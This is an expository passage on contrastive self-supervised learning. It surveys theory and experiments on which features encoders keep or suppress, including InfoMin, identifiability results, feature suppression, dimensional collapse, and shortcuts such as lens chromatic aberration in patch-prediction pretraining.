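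A more controlled experiment used videos of a handwritten digit moving across a background photograph. One view was a stretch of video, and the other was a single frame built to share only chosen factors with it. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained linear readouts for the digit, the background and the digit's position. The digit and the background each have ten classes, so guessing either one gives an error of about 90%.

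| What the views share | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background only | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position only | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| (Trained with labels) | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

Each factor could be read out far more accurately when it was the only one the views shared than when they shared only one of the others. Encoders did keep some information that the objective didn't reward. When the views shared only position, the digit's identity could not help match them, yet a linear readout still identified the digit much better than guessing. Sharing a factor also does not guarantee that the encoder keeps it. When the views shared all three factors, the encoder kept the background and almost nothing about the digit.

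InfoMin also requires the designer to know the task. Tian and colleagues trained a network to recolour images so that the colour channels, used as views, shared as little information as possible. Without labels, the network usually removed too much information. Accuracy with views made from standard red, green and blue channels averaged 82.4% and varied widely between runs, compared with 81.5% for the unmodified channels. When the team used 5,000 labelled images to make the views keep information about the label, accuracy rose to 86.0%. A general-purpose encoder has no single label to protect, and information that is irrelevant to one task may be needed for another.

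### When a task needs what only one view has

Wang and colleagues reject the assumption for this reason. Their example is a video and its soundtrack, which share enough to identify a person but not enough to track an object across the screen. If a minimal encoding contains only shared information, its shortfall on a task T is exactly the information about T that the other view lacks:

$$I(v_1;T)=I(z_1^{\min};T)+I(v_1;T\mid v_2)$$

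Other sufficient encodings can do better, because they may keep some of the last term by chance.

To test this, the team added a term that raises the information between an encoding and its input. When they trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the term left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 85.8% but raised accuracy on a flower dataset from 42.8% to 54.2%. Without the term, accuracy on other datasets fell as training went on, which fits a gradual loss of unshared information. However, these gains do not show whether the missing information was unshared, because an encoder can also fail to keep features that both views share, and the added term could restore those too.

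*Factorized Contrastive Learning* (2023) makes the corresponding argument for data from different sources, such as images and text. It proves that standard contrastive learning is suboptimal when the views are non-redundant, meaning that at least one has task information the other lacks. The proof assumes that the learned encoding of each view contains no task information beyond what the other view has. *Modeling Multiple Views via Implicitly Preserving Global Consistency and Local Complementarity* (2022) attributes the problem to the objective, which in standard methods has no term for extracting useful information specific to one view. *Poly-View Contrastive Learning* (2024) suggests that more views could help, because several views together may contain more of the information a task needs.

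*Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (Choi and Kwak, 2026) models each input as a shared factor X_S plus a factor unique to that input, with all the factors independent. The mutual information between the inputs is then H(X_S), the entropy of the shared factor, and the unique factors contribute nothing. In a dataset that pairs pictures of dogs with recordings of barking, "dog" is shared, but "black" is unique to the picture because a recording has no colour.

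The contrastive objective does not require encoders to keep unique factors, but it does not require them to discard those factors either, since the mutual information would be just as high if the encoders copied their inputs unchanged. Choi and Kwak conclude that contrastive encoders inevitably lose task information whenever the task depends on a unique factor. This does not follow from the objective alone, because their proof also assumes that the encodings depend only on the shared factor.

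When encoders have a limited number of dimensions, alignment can conflict with keeping information specific to one modality. *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (Thoreau, Levillain and Derksen, 2025) analyses two linear encoders that each output K numbers. For example, one might encode radar images of a forest to predict canopy height and biomass, and the other might encode optical images to predict chlorophyll and nitrogen. The optical encoder is already the best one for its own targets. The radar encoder has to minimise the error on its own targets plus λ times the error in predicting the optical encoding, where λ sets the weight of alignment. If the optical data predict their own targets well and the radar targets badly, no radar encoder can minimise both errors, and the radar encoder's K numbers predict the radar targets less well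 than the raw radar data do.

Thoreau and colleagues state several limits to this result. They modelled alignment as regression, not as InfoNCE. Their assumptions are hard to check on real data, and the theorem does not determine how much information is lost. With nonlinear encoders and synthetic images, closer alignment went with worse predictions, although the difference was insignificant when alignment had a small weight. On real satellite data, alignment did not reduce accuracy in identifying tree species, measured on the training set. Optical images alone were about 20 percentage points more accurate than radar alone, so the radar may have had no unique information to lose.

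### What an agent needs in order to act

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that bring reward. Engineers often pretrain an encoder on recorded states and then train the agent on the encodings. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) asked which pretraining objectives are safe for this purpose. They call an objective sufficient if every encoder that maximises it gives two states the same encoding only when each action is worth the same in both states.

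| Objective | What it measures | Sufficient for every reward? |
|---|---|---|
| I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) | How well the state and action predict the next state | Yes |
| I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t) | How well the state alone predicts a later state | No |
| I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \| Z_t) | How well two states reveal the action taken between them | No |

The state-only objective fails because its first view leaves out the action. In one small environment, two states lead to the same successors, but with the effects of the two actions swapped. If the recorded agent acted at random, both states are followed by the same distribution of successors, so an encoder can merge them without lowering the objective. An agent looking for the reward, however, has to act differently in the two states. Planning with the merged states earned a return of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the original states. When the first view also includes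 the action, the difference between the states helps identify the matching successor.

An encoder trained to recover the action can instead ignore whatever the agent does not control. For example, it can ignore the colour of a traffic light, which determines what a driver should do but does not depend on the driver. This can still happen when the encoder is also trained to predict the immediate reward.

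Rakelly and colleagues confirmed both failures in a video game in which the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 recorded steps of random play, froze them, and then trained agents on the encodings. With the action-recovery objective, the fruit's position was hard to decode from the encodings, and the agents learned more slowly and played worse. In a second version of the game, the player also had to open a gripper. Because a single random action could reverse the gripper's state, encoders trained with the state-only objective kept so little information about it that it could be guessed from the encodings no better than chance.

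The objective that includes the action passed both tests. Its guarantee assumes perfect optimisation, data that cover every state, and observations that reveal the full state. The objective also retains all predictable information, whether or not any task needs it.

### Theorems about recovering the underlying factors

Under some conditions, contrastive training provably recovers the factors that generated the data. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues proved one such result in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021). They divide the factors behind an image into content, which augmentation leaves fixed, and style, which augmentation may change and which may depend on content. Their theorem concerns block recovery of the content. Li, Sun and colleagues explain how this differs from component-wise recovery in *A Dialogue between Causal and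 Traditional Representation Learning* (2026). In component-wise recovery, each learned coordinate corresponds to one true factor. In block recovery, a group of learned coordinates is an invertible function of a group of true factors, so it keeps all the information about those factors but may mix them together.

Content here means whatever the augmentations preserve. A watermark that stays legible in every crop is content, and the colour of a flower is style if the augmentations change it. The theorem therefore supports the same conclusion as the dog example and adds a guarantee for the content. The guarantee also requires an embedding with enough dimensions to hold all the content.

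Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues proved a stronger kind of recovery in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021). They assume that each item comes from a point z, spread uniformly over a sphere, and that different points always produce different items. The positive comes from a nearby point z̃, drawn with probability density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere. A larger κ keeps the pairs closer together. The embedding lies on a sphere of the same dimension. Under these conditions, an encoder that minimises the loss with unlimited negatives recovers the original points up to a rotation or reflection.

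The proof compares two distributions. Let h(z) be the embedding of the item that comes from z. With unlimited negatives, the loss equals, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of positives and the one that the encoder implies, which is proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ). Cross-entropy is lowest when the two match. If the temperature τ is 1/κ, they match only when

$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)=z^\top\tilde z$$

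for almost all pairs. The encoder then preserves every angle between points, and the only maps of a sphere to itself that do so are rotations and reflections.

This is compatible with the proposition of Robinson and colleagues that an optimal encoder may suppress any given feature, because the two models assume different embedding sizes relative to the features. In Zimmermann's model, the embedding has as many dimensions as all the factors together, whereas in Robinson's it has only as many as each single feature, so one feature can fill it and leave no room for the others.

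The pairs also differ. Robinson's two views of an item have exactly the same features, so the pairs don't show which different values are close to each other. An encoder could rearrange the points on the sphere arbitrarily and still minimise the loss, as long as the embeddings remained uniform. Zimmermann's pairs are close but not identical, and closer pairs are more common. An encoder that separates neighbouring points therefore assigns the wrong probabilities to the candidates, which raises the loss.

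### Pairs that never vary a factor

Zimmermann's result needs positives that vary every factor, and ordinary pairs rarely do. No crop or change of colour turns a photograph of a terrier into one of a poodle. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, made the requirement precise as the diversity condition. For almost every anchor z and every region A of the space of factors,

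$$P(\tilde z\in A\mid z)=0\;\Rightarrow\;P(z\in A)=0$$

The condition requires a positive example to have some chance, however small, of landing anywhere the data can be. A von Mises–Fisher distribution meets this condition because its density is above zero over the whole sphere.

To see what happens otherwise, the team split each point into a part u that the two views always share and a part v that varies between them. Negatives still came from the whole sphere. The team proved that some distorted encoder then has a strictly lower loss than any encoder that preserves the geometry. Their example shrinks v by a factor λ slightly below one and rescales the result to length one:

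$$h_\lambda(u,v)=\frac{(u,\lambda v)}{\lVert(u,\lambda v)\rVert}$$

Positive pairs agree on u and differ only in v, so shrinking v makes them more similar. Suppose u has length 0.6, v has length 0.8, and the two versions of v are 60 degrees apart. The cosine between the views is 0.68 without shrinking and 0.85 when v is scaled by λ = 0.5. Shrinking also makes the embeddings less uniform, which raises the loss, but for a slight distortion this increase is negligible next to the decrease from better alignment. Slightly shrinking whatever varies between views therefore lowers the loss, and the same tendency separates content from style. The theorem compares values of the loss with unlimited negatives and does not predict the result of training.

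Zaliaduonis and colleagues also derived a corrected loss, in which all the negatives have the same u as the anchor. Encoders that preserve the geometry are then among the best solutions, but not the only ones. If u is a single number, for example, an encoder can drop its sign without changing any similarity that enters the loss, because every candidate has the same u. The corrected loss is also hard to apply to real data, where u is unknown. They instead use further augmentations of the anchor's own image as negatives, which removes much of the incentive to tell different images apart. They present the corrected loss mainly as a theoretical diagnostic.

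Experiments to test the theory used points from a sphere in three dimensions. The points were turned into observations in five ways, from leaving them unchanged to passing them through a neural network. R² measured how well a linear function of the embedding predicted the original coordinates, with 1 meaning perfect recovery.

| Pairs and method | R² |
|---|---|
| All coordinates vary, general-purpose network | 0.99–1.00 |
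| One coordinate fixed, general-purpose network | 0.05–0.25 (0.72 in one case) |
| One coordinate fixed, corrected loss | 0.60–0.65 |
| One coordinate fixed, network built to undo the process | 0.88–1.00 |

When the observations were the points themselves and one coordinate was fixed, the general-purpose network reached a lower loss than the network with the right structure (5.71 compared with 6.06), but its R² was only 0.06, compared with 0.99. With 2,000 candidates and a temperature of 0.3, perfect alignment and uniformity would give a loss of about 5.70. The general-purpose network had almost reached that minimum, which suggests that it had dropped the two varying coordinates and spread the fixed one over the sphere in a scrambled form.

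The scores for the corrected loss also fit the theory. An encoder that recovered everything except the sign of the fixed coordinate would have an R² of two thirds, slightly above the measured values. In a separate test with ten coordinates, fixing one reduced R² from 0.97 to 0.02. A low R² does not prove that information was lost, though, because a nonlinear method may still be able to recover a scrambled coordinate.

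The specialised networks showed that architecture can make up for poor pairs, but they had the structure of the generating process built in. Nobody has an equivalent description of how photographs arise. As a rough test on real images, the team trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of encoder, each with about 11 million parameters: a convolutional network, a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) and a plain fully connected network. They trained each encoder with all augmentations, with cropping only, and with all augmentations except cropping, in five runs of 200 epochs.

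The full set of augmentations gave the highest linear-probe accuracy for every architecture. The convolutional network always did best and the fully connected one worst, and the gap between them was much wider without cropping. This fits the theory if cropping varies more of the underlying factors than the other augmentations do. But the true factors behind CIFAR-10 are unknown, so the experiment measured classification accuracy rather than recovery of those factors. Removing cropping also makes the matching task easier, which alone could have lowered accuracy.

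## Why training settles on the easiest feature

Many encoders reach nearly the same contrastive loss, including some that ignore most of what a photograph shows. The path of training determines which one results. Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest at that moment. If overall colour is easy to detect, the encoder starts to use it early. Once colour identifies most of the positives, little loss remains, so the gradient for learning to detect shapes is weak.

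### How the gradient fades

Write p⁺ for the probability that the softmax gives the positive, and p_j for the probability of the j-th negative. Differentiating the loss with respect to the anchor's embedding z gives

$$\nabla_z\,\ell=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\sum_j p_j\,z_j^- -(1-p^+)\,z^+\Big]$$

Training moves the anchor against this gradient, towards the positive and away from the negatives. The probabilities p_j add up to 1 − p⁺, so both terms scale with 1 − p⁺, the softmax error. Robinson and colleagues derived the same factors for the gradients on the positive and the negatives.

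In the earlier example of four photographs in four colours, a network that guesses has a softmax error of 0.75. An encoder that has learned only colour has an error of about 0.00014 at temperature 0.1, more than 5,000 times smaller. The same gradient trains the weights that could detect shapes, so they almost stop changing too.

At high temperatures the gradient fades for a different reason. With 1,024 candidates, a temperature of 0.5 and all negatives at right angles to the anchor, the softmax error is still 0.99 when the two views match perfectly. But if the negatives are spread evenly around the anchor, their contributions to the gradient cancel. The remaining gradient points along the anchor, so it cannot change the direction of a vector whose length is fixed.

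*Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that during the first 200 steps of training, gradients shrank roughly in proportion to one minus the cosine similarity between anchor and positive. The paper treats this as a cause of slow training and does not track which features went unlearned. The claim that shrinking gradients cause features to go unlearned is therefore an inference, though the controlled experiments described below support it.

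### Why the easy feature comes first

A linear model makes the race between features explicit. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, studied an encoder that only multiplies its input x by a matrix W, with augmentations that add random noise. They used a version of InfoNCE based on squared distances and left the embeddings free to vary in length. With very small training steps, the weights follow

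$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WX,\qquad X=\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top-\sum_i(1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i'-x_i)(x_i'-x_i)^\top$$

Here x_i and x_i′ are the two views of item i, α_ij is the softmax probability of picking item j for anchor i, and α_ii is the probability of picking the correct match. The first sum measures how much different items vary in each direction, and the second measures how much augmentation changes a single item. A feature grows fastest if it differs a lot between items and augmentation doesn't change it.

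While X stays roughly constant, the weights grow exponentially. If the colour weights grow at rate 1 and the shape weights at rate 0.5, the shape weights will have grown only about 32-fold by the time the colour weights have grown 1,000-fold. Every term in X contains the probability of a wrong answer, so X shrinks as colour starts to identify the positives, and the shape weights, already behind, grow even more slowly.

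However, the encoder cannot use colour to tell apart two photographs of the same colour, so the probability α_ij for such a pair stays high. The difference x_i − x_j then contains only features other than colour, and the encoder starts to learn those. An easy feature therefore keeps the encoder from learning harder ones only if it has enough values to separate nearly all the candidates, or if the temperature is too high for the remaining confusions to have much effect.

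*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that weights grow faster in the directions of common features early in training, which makes rare features harder to capture. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) analyses a system that locates two sound sources in a video. The source whose sound and image match better at the start dominates training, and the gradients for the other source fade. A thresholding step in this system strengthens the effect, so the result does not apply directly to plain InfoNCE.

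How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the negatives. If every photograph in a batch is green, colour is useless for matching. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on audio embeddings, argues that batch composition determines both which attribute a network learns and how fast it learns.

### A large digit beside a small one

Chen and colleagues tested how features compete, using images in which they controlled the competition. They began with a case where no feature had an advantage, placing between one and 16 handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide, on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. They trained SimCLR on these images with random cropping and resizing, then tested how accurately a linear classifier could identify a single digit from the frozen representation. With randomly placed digits, accuracy was 98.9% whether the training images contained one digit or eight,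 and 96.4% with 16. So having several objects in an image does not by itself prevent a network from learning about each of them.

The team then used two digits. The first was always 20 pixels wide, while the second ranged from 20 to 80. The table shows how accurately linear classifiers identified the first digit.

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Trained with labels | Untrained network |
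|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% | 16.5% |
| 30 | 98.8% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 16.7% |
| 40 | 98.3% | 96.2% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 60 | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% | 16.6% |
| 70 | 19.8% | 74.5% | 99.1% | 16.9% |
| 80 | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% | 16.5% |

At temperature 0.2, accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.3% to 24.9% as the other digit grew from 40 to 60 pixels. When the other digit was 80 pixels, the network identified it 99.4% of the time but identified the small one little better than a network with random weights would.

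The comparison rules out some simpler explanations for the drop. The small digit stayed the same size throughout, so only overlap with the large digit could have made it harder to see. Overlap cannot explain the drop, since a network trained with labels on such images still reached 99.0%. The large digit did not interfere with the test either, because each test image contained only one digit, so the network had not learned to represent small digits even when they appeared alone.

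No two handwritten digits are alike, so a large, clear digit is probably enough to distinguish almost every image in a batch from the others. The lower temperature delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A lower temperature concentrates training on the most similar negatives, which here are probably images with similar large digits. The small digit helps to tell those images apart.

### Digits over photographs, and random bits

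In a second test, Chen and colleagues gave each ImageNet photograph an image of a handwritten digit and stamped nine copies of it at fixed positions before cropping and recolouring. They controlled how much the digits could help to match the photographs by varying the number of different digit images. A single image shared by all the photographs cannot help, but thousands of different ones can.

As the number of digits rose, linear classifiers identified digits more accurately and the photographed objects much less accurately. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head barely affected this trade-off. The digits hardly affected a network trained on the ImageNet labels, which could still recognise the objects.

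The third test used a competing feature whose information content was known exactly. For each image, the team drew a random whole number and wrote it in binary in extra channels alongside the colour channels, repeating the same bits at every pixel. Augmentation changed the colours but not these bits, so both views of an image shared them.

On handwritten digits, a few extra bits were enough to make accuracy drop sharply. The same happened on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size, or adding a memory of past negatives, did not prevent it. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the network ignore the picture completely. Two images sometimes drew the same number, so the real information was slightly less than the nominal number of bits. A lower temperature helped a little, but it also reduced accuracy when there were no extra bits.

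Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the saturation described earlier, in which a short code leaves almost no loss to reduce. A larger batch can contain more examples than a very short code can distinguish, but each extra bit in the code multiplies the batch size needed, so the batch would soon have to be larger than the dataset.

The architecture alone cannot explain the failure, because the random bits hardly harmed a variational autoencoder with a network of the same size. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and learns to reconstruct the image from it, so its loss stays high if the code contains only the random bits.

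The other comparison was with BYOL, a method without negatives that trains a network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on another view. In preliminary experiments, the random code did hurt BYOL. BYOL has no softmax over candidates, so softmax saturation cannot be the whole explanation. A random code shared by both views is just as useful when the task is only to make the views agree, because the code in one view perfectly predicts the code in the other.

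All three tests used artificial images, which the team acknowledges are not fully realistic. The tests show that one feature can prevent a network from learning another, but not how often this happens with ordinary photographs, where easy and hard features are usually correlated.

### Lower loss, worse features

If an easy feature lowers the loss while displacing harder ones, a lower loss could go with a worse representation. The correlations that Robinson and colleagues measured, described earlier, fit this pattern. Encoders with a lower loss represented the easy features, colour and pasted digits, better but represented the others worse. This contradicts a common reading of Wang and Isola's results, that a lower loss means a better representation.

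Wang and Isola found that encoders with better alignment and uniformity on ordinary STL-10 images also recognized objects better. Robinson and colleagues pasted nine copies of a digit over each STL-10 photograph and found that encoders with a lower loss recognized objects worse. The comparison is limited because the two studies varied different training settings and only seven encoders were trained on the images with digits. Still, it suggests that a lower loss is a good sign only when the features that lower it are the ones a later task needs.

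Colour was an easy feature by an independent measure, because a linear classifier could predict it accurately from an untrained network's representation. It had only ten values, so about a tenth of the negatives shared the anchor's colour. As calculated earlier, though, encoding these ten colours alone can achieve about four-fifths of the largest possible estimate of mutual information at temperature 0.5, the default in these experiments.

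Training can also destroy information that was present at the start. In the settings that made matching easiest, linear classifiers recognised the photographed objects less accurately after training than before it. (Robinson and colleagues also found that harder negatives and lower temperatures favoured the neglected features at the expense of the easy ones.)

### The simplest solution in a linear model

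Fading gradients explain why training slows down, but they do not show that a harder feature will stay unlearned however long training continues. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, addressed this by asking which of the optimal encoders is the simplest. In their model, an input is a sum of features that point in perpendicular directions:

$$x=y\,\phi_1v_1+s\,\phi_2v_2+\rho\,\phi_kv_k+\xi$$

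The class feature v₁ might separate dogs (y = 1) from cats (y = −1), and the subclass feature v₂ might separate fluffy animals (s = 1) from others (s = −1). Each image also has one irrelevant feature v_k, chosen at random from v₃ to v_K. This feature might be the background, with ρ = 1 for grass and ρ = −1 for forest. The numbers φ set the strength of each feature, and ξ is noise.

The encoder is linear, with p output numbers, and the team replaced InfoNCE with a loss that is easier to analyse, the spectral contrastive loss:

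$$\mathcal{L}=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

Xue and colleagues studied a loss that pulls positives together and pushes negatives apart, but has no softmax or temperature. Many sets of weights minimise this loss, because inputs have far more dimensions than there are training images. Some changes to the weights therefore leave every training output unchanged but alter the outputs for new images. Of these minimisers, they analysed the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

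Their first theorem on feature suppression concerns the embedding width, p. It uses a list of numbers made up of 1, which stands for a constant offset, and the variance of each feature. The variance is φ₁² for the class, φ₂² for the subclass and φ_k²/(K − 2) for each irrelevant feature, which appears in only one image out of K − 2. If p is at most K and the class variance is not among the p largest numbers in the list, then with high probability the smallest-norm encoder drops the class feature completely, even though another encoder with the same loss keeps it.

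For example, suppose K = 4 and the encoder has four outputs. The class has strength 0.8, the subclass 1, and each of two kinds of background 1.2. The list is then 1, 0.64, 1, 0.72 and 0.72. The class has the smallest number, so the simplest encoder leaves it out, represents the backgrounds, and cannot tell dogs from cats. If the strength of each background drops to 1.1, its variance falls to 0.605 and the encoder represents the class. With five outputs, the encoder can represent everything on the list.

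The second theorem covers the case where there are so many irrelevant features that almost every image has one of its own, and augmentation preserves them while slightly perturbing the class feature. The smallest-norm encoder then drops the class feature, however many outputs it has. A watermark that is unique to each image and survives every augmentation would be one such irrelevant feature. The theorem may also explain why, in the moving-digit videos of Tian and colleagues, the encoder kept the background and lost the digit when the views shared both. It suggests fixing the problem with augmentations that disrupt the irrelevant feature.

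Both theorems describe the smallest-norm encoder, but nobody has proved that gradient descent finds it in this setting. Xue and colleagues provide experimental evidence that it does. When they trained the linear model by gradient descent and gradually strengthened one irrelevant feature, the class feature disappeared once the irrelevant feature had the larger variance, as the first theorem predicts. When the two variances were equal, training sometimes kept one feature and sometimes the other.

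They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with two random bits added. Widening the whole network from 4 to 128 filters in its first block raised accuracy on the ten object classes from 34% to 77%. Widening only the last block 16-fold raised it to 58%. This second result is better evidence about the embedding because the earlier layers stayed the same. Wider networks usually do better on ordinary images too, so part of the gain may be unrelated to suppression. With 15 random bits added to handwritten digits, a wider embedding did not solve the problem.

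A network can also lose a feature it has already learned. In supervised contrastive learning, any two images with the same label count as a positive pair. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-100, using 20 broad labels, and tested how well its representations separated the 100 finer classes. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell to a low value, while accuracy on the broad labels did not drop.

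For the linear model, they proved that features that vary within a class are learned early in training, but only observed that these features are later lost. They suggest this happens because the two parts of the gradient scale differently with the weights. The part that pulls positives together is proportional to the weights, whereas the part that pushes embeddings apart grows with the cube of the weights. Attraction therefore dominates while the weights are small, and the model learns features at both levels of detail. When repulsion catches up, it removes the features that vary within a class.

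The amount of data may also affect how long a network relies on a simple solution. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats an ordinary supervised classifier as a way to compress labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the classifier, plus the extra bits needed for each label because its predictions are imperfect. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.05. The shortcut has the shorter total length up to 2,000 examples, after which the better rule does. In experiments with coloured digits, networks switched between features much as this account predicts.

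Contrastive shortcuts may take more data to overcome. A 20-bit code wastes only about 0.001 bits per anchor when there are 1,024 candidates. By the same arithmetic, an encoder that took 900 more bits to describe would need some 900,000 examples to save as many bits as it added. Extending the argument to contrastive learning is speculative, because Marty and colleagues tested only classifiers trained with labels.

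### Embeddings that fill only some directions

Negatives prevent total collapse but not dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings vary in some directions and hardly at all in others. To test for it, researchers compute the covariance matrix of the embeddings and find its singular values, which here are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. A value near zero means the network hardly uses that direction.

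Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs and found that some of the 128 singular values had dropped to almost zero. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) also reports dimensional collapse in SimCLR on two smaller datasets. On CIFAR-100, a variant that outputs probability distributions instead of points had nearly twice as many dominant directions as SimCLR.

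Jing and colleagues identified two causes of collapse. One is strong augmentation, whose effect follows from the equation for the linear encoder. If augmentation changes a feature more than the feature varies between items, X has a negative eigenvalue in that direction, and the weights decay exponentially. For instance, if the weighted variance is 1 between items and 1.5 from augmentation, the eigenvalue is −0.5 and the weights decay as e^(−0.5t). The proof assumes that X stays fixed, although it changes during training. A simulation with a small linear network, in which X could change, produced the same collapse.

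The other cause operates even when augmentation is weak, but only in networks with more than one layer. When a linear encoder has two layers, training tends to align their directions. In each shared direction, the strengths σ₁ and σ₂ of the two layers then follow

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=g\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2,\qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt}=g\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2$$

where g depends on how useful that direction is for matching. Each layer multiplies the signal that the other receives, so directions that start out strong pull away from the rest.

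For example, suppose two directions are equally useful, with g = 1 throughout. Both layers start with a strength of 0.1 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second. By the time the first direction has grown tenfold, the second has grown by only 15%. In a single-layer encoder with the same g, both would have grown tenfold. A small random advantage at the start can therefore determine which direction a deep network uses. The equations prove only that weak directions lag behind. The evidence that they stay small to the end of training comes from simulations.

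*Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) proposes a third cause, a learning rate that is too high. The paper proves that the gradient of InfoNCE is zero when all the embeddings lie on one line, so training can get stuck there. In a simulation of 50 points that only repelled one another, a learning rate of 1 made them overshoot and collapse onto a line.

An encoder can fill every direction without learning what its designers wanted. The earlier encoder that gave each 20-bit code a random direction would use all 128 dimensions and represent nothing in the photograph. Conversely, an encoder can pack several features into a few directions, although a linear classifier may then struggle to separate them. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also rejects the simple rule that embeddings with more active directions are better.

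The same paper finds that the collapse affects the layer whose output goes into the loss, while the layer before it hardly changes. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also reports that the collapse occurs after the projection head, not before it. When Jing and colleagues removed the head from SimCLR, the collapse occurred in the representation instead, and ImageNet linear-probe accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 61.1% with a linear head and 66.5% with a nonlinear one.

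The theory predicts that a linear head helps by scaling directions differently, not by rotating them, because the encoder can learn any rotation itself. Further tests supported this. A head that could only rotate the representation gave 52.2% accuracy, hardly better than using no head, while one that passed on a fixed part of the representation gave 62.7%. The theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear head, the kind SimCLR uses, protects the representation.

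## Shortcuts found in real training systems

The shortcuts in this section were unintentional, unlike the digits and random bits that Chen and colleagues added to images to see which features a network would neglect. Researchers found these shortcuts in camera lenses, normalisation layers, token positions and microphones, sometimes after noticing that a network was solving its training task almost perfectly but learning little else.

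### Lens fringes and continuing edges

One well-documented case is older than InfoNCE. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to predict which of eight positions one patch of a photograph occupied relative to a neighbouring patch. They hoped the network would learn about objects and their parts, because placing a patch is much easier once you recognise the object. The task is classification, with no positives or negatives, but it can go wrong in the same way as contrastive learning.

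Doersch et al. (2015) expected one shortcut from the start. A line or texture that runs from one patch into the next shows how the two fit together, so the researchers left a gap of 48 pixels between the 96-pixel patches and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

The other shortcut surprised the team. Some of the patches that the network treated as most similar had nothing in common except their location in the photograph. The team traced this to chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras the green channel ends up a little smaller than the red and blue ones. This leaves green and magenta fringes that depend on where a patch lay on the lens. A network can use these fringes to infer the absolute positions of two patches, and from those their relative position.

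To confirm the explanation, the team trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates directly. The network was not very accurate overall, but on the 10% of images where it did best, the average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) points out that aberration varies between lenses, which may be why the cue worked well for only some photographs.

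Doersch and colleagues tried two fixes. The first subtracts the green-magenta component from every pixel's colour, which raised the error on the best 10% of images to 0.321. This doesn't prove that part of the cue survived, because some images would beat the average by luck. The second fix keeps one colour channel of each patch and replaces the other two with noise. An object detector scored 39.8% on the standard PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark without pretraining, 45.7% after pretraining with the first fix, and 46.3% with the second. The paper gives no score for pretraining without a fix, so the shortcut's effect on this score is unknown.

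*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016) measured the harm from such shortcuts in a related task. The network received nine shuffled tiles of a photograph and had to identify which of 100 arrangements the researchers had used. They left gaps between the tiles to interrupt edges, gave every tile the same average brightness and contrast, and shifted the colour channels against each other by up to 2 pixels to disguise chromatic aberration. They then removed these safeguards one at a time.

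| Safeguard removed | Puzzle accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 52.6% |
| Colour shifts | 89% | 51.1% |
| Equal brightness and contrast | 90% | 43.5% |
| Gaps between tiles | 98% | 47.7% |

Each removal made the puzzle easier and the features worse. Removing the gaps raised puzzle accuracy by 10 points and lowered detection performance by 5. When the tiles' brightness and contrast were no longer equalised, puzzle accuracy rose by only 2 points, but detection performance fell by 9. A small gain on the training task can therefore accompany a large loss elsewhere, although equalising the tiles may also have helped for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

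### Colour histograms in SimCLR

Doersch and colleagues also considered training a network to detect whether one patch comes from a different photograph, a task closer to contrastive learning. They rejected it as trivial because the network could solve it from colour statistics and lighting alone.

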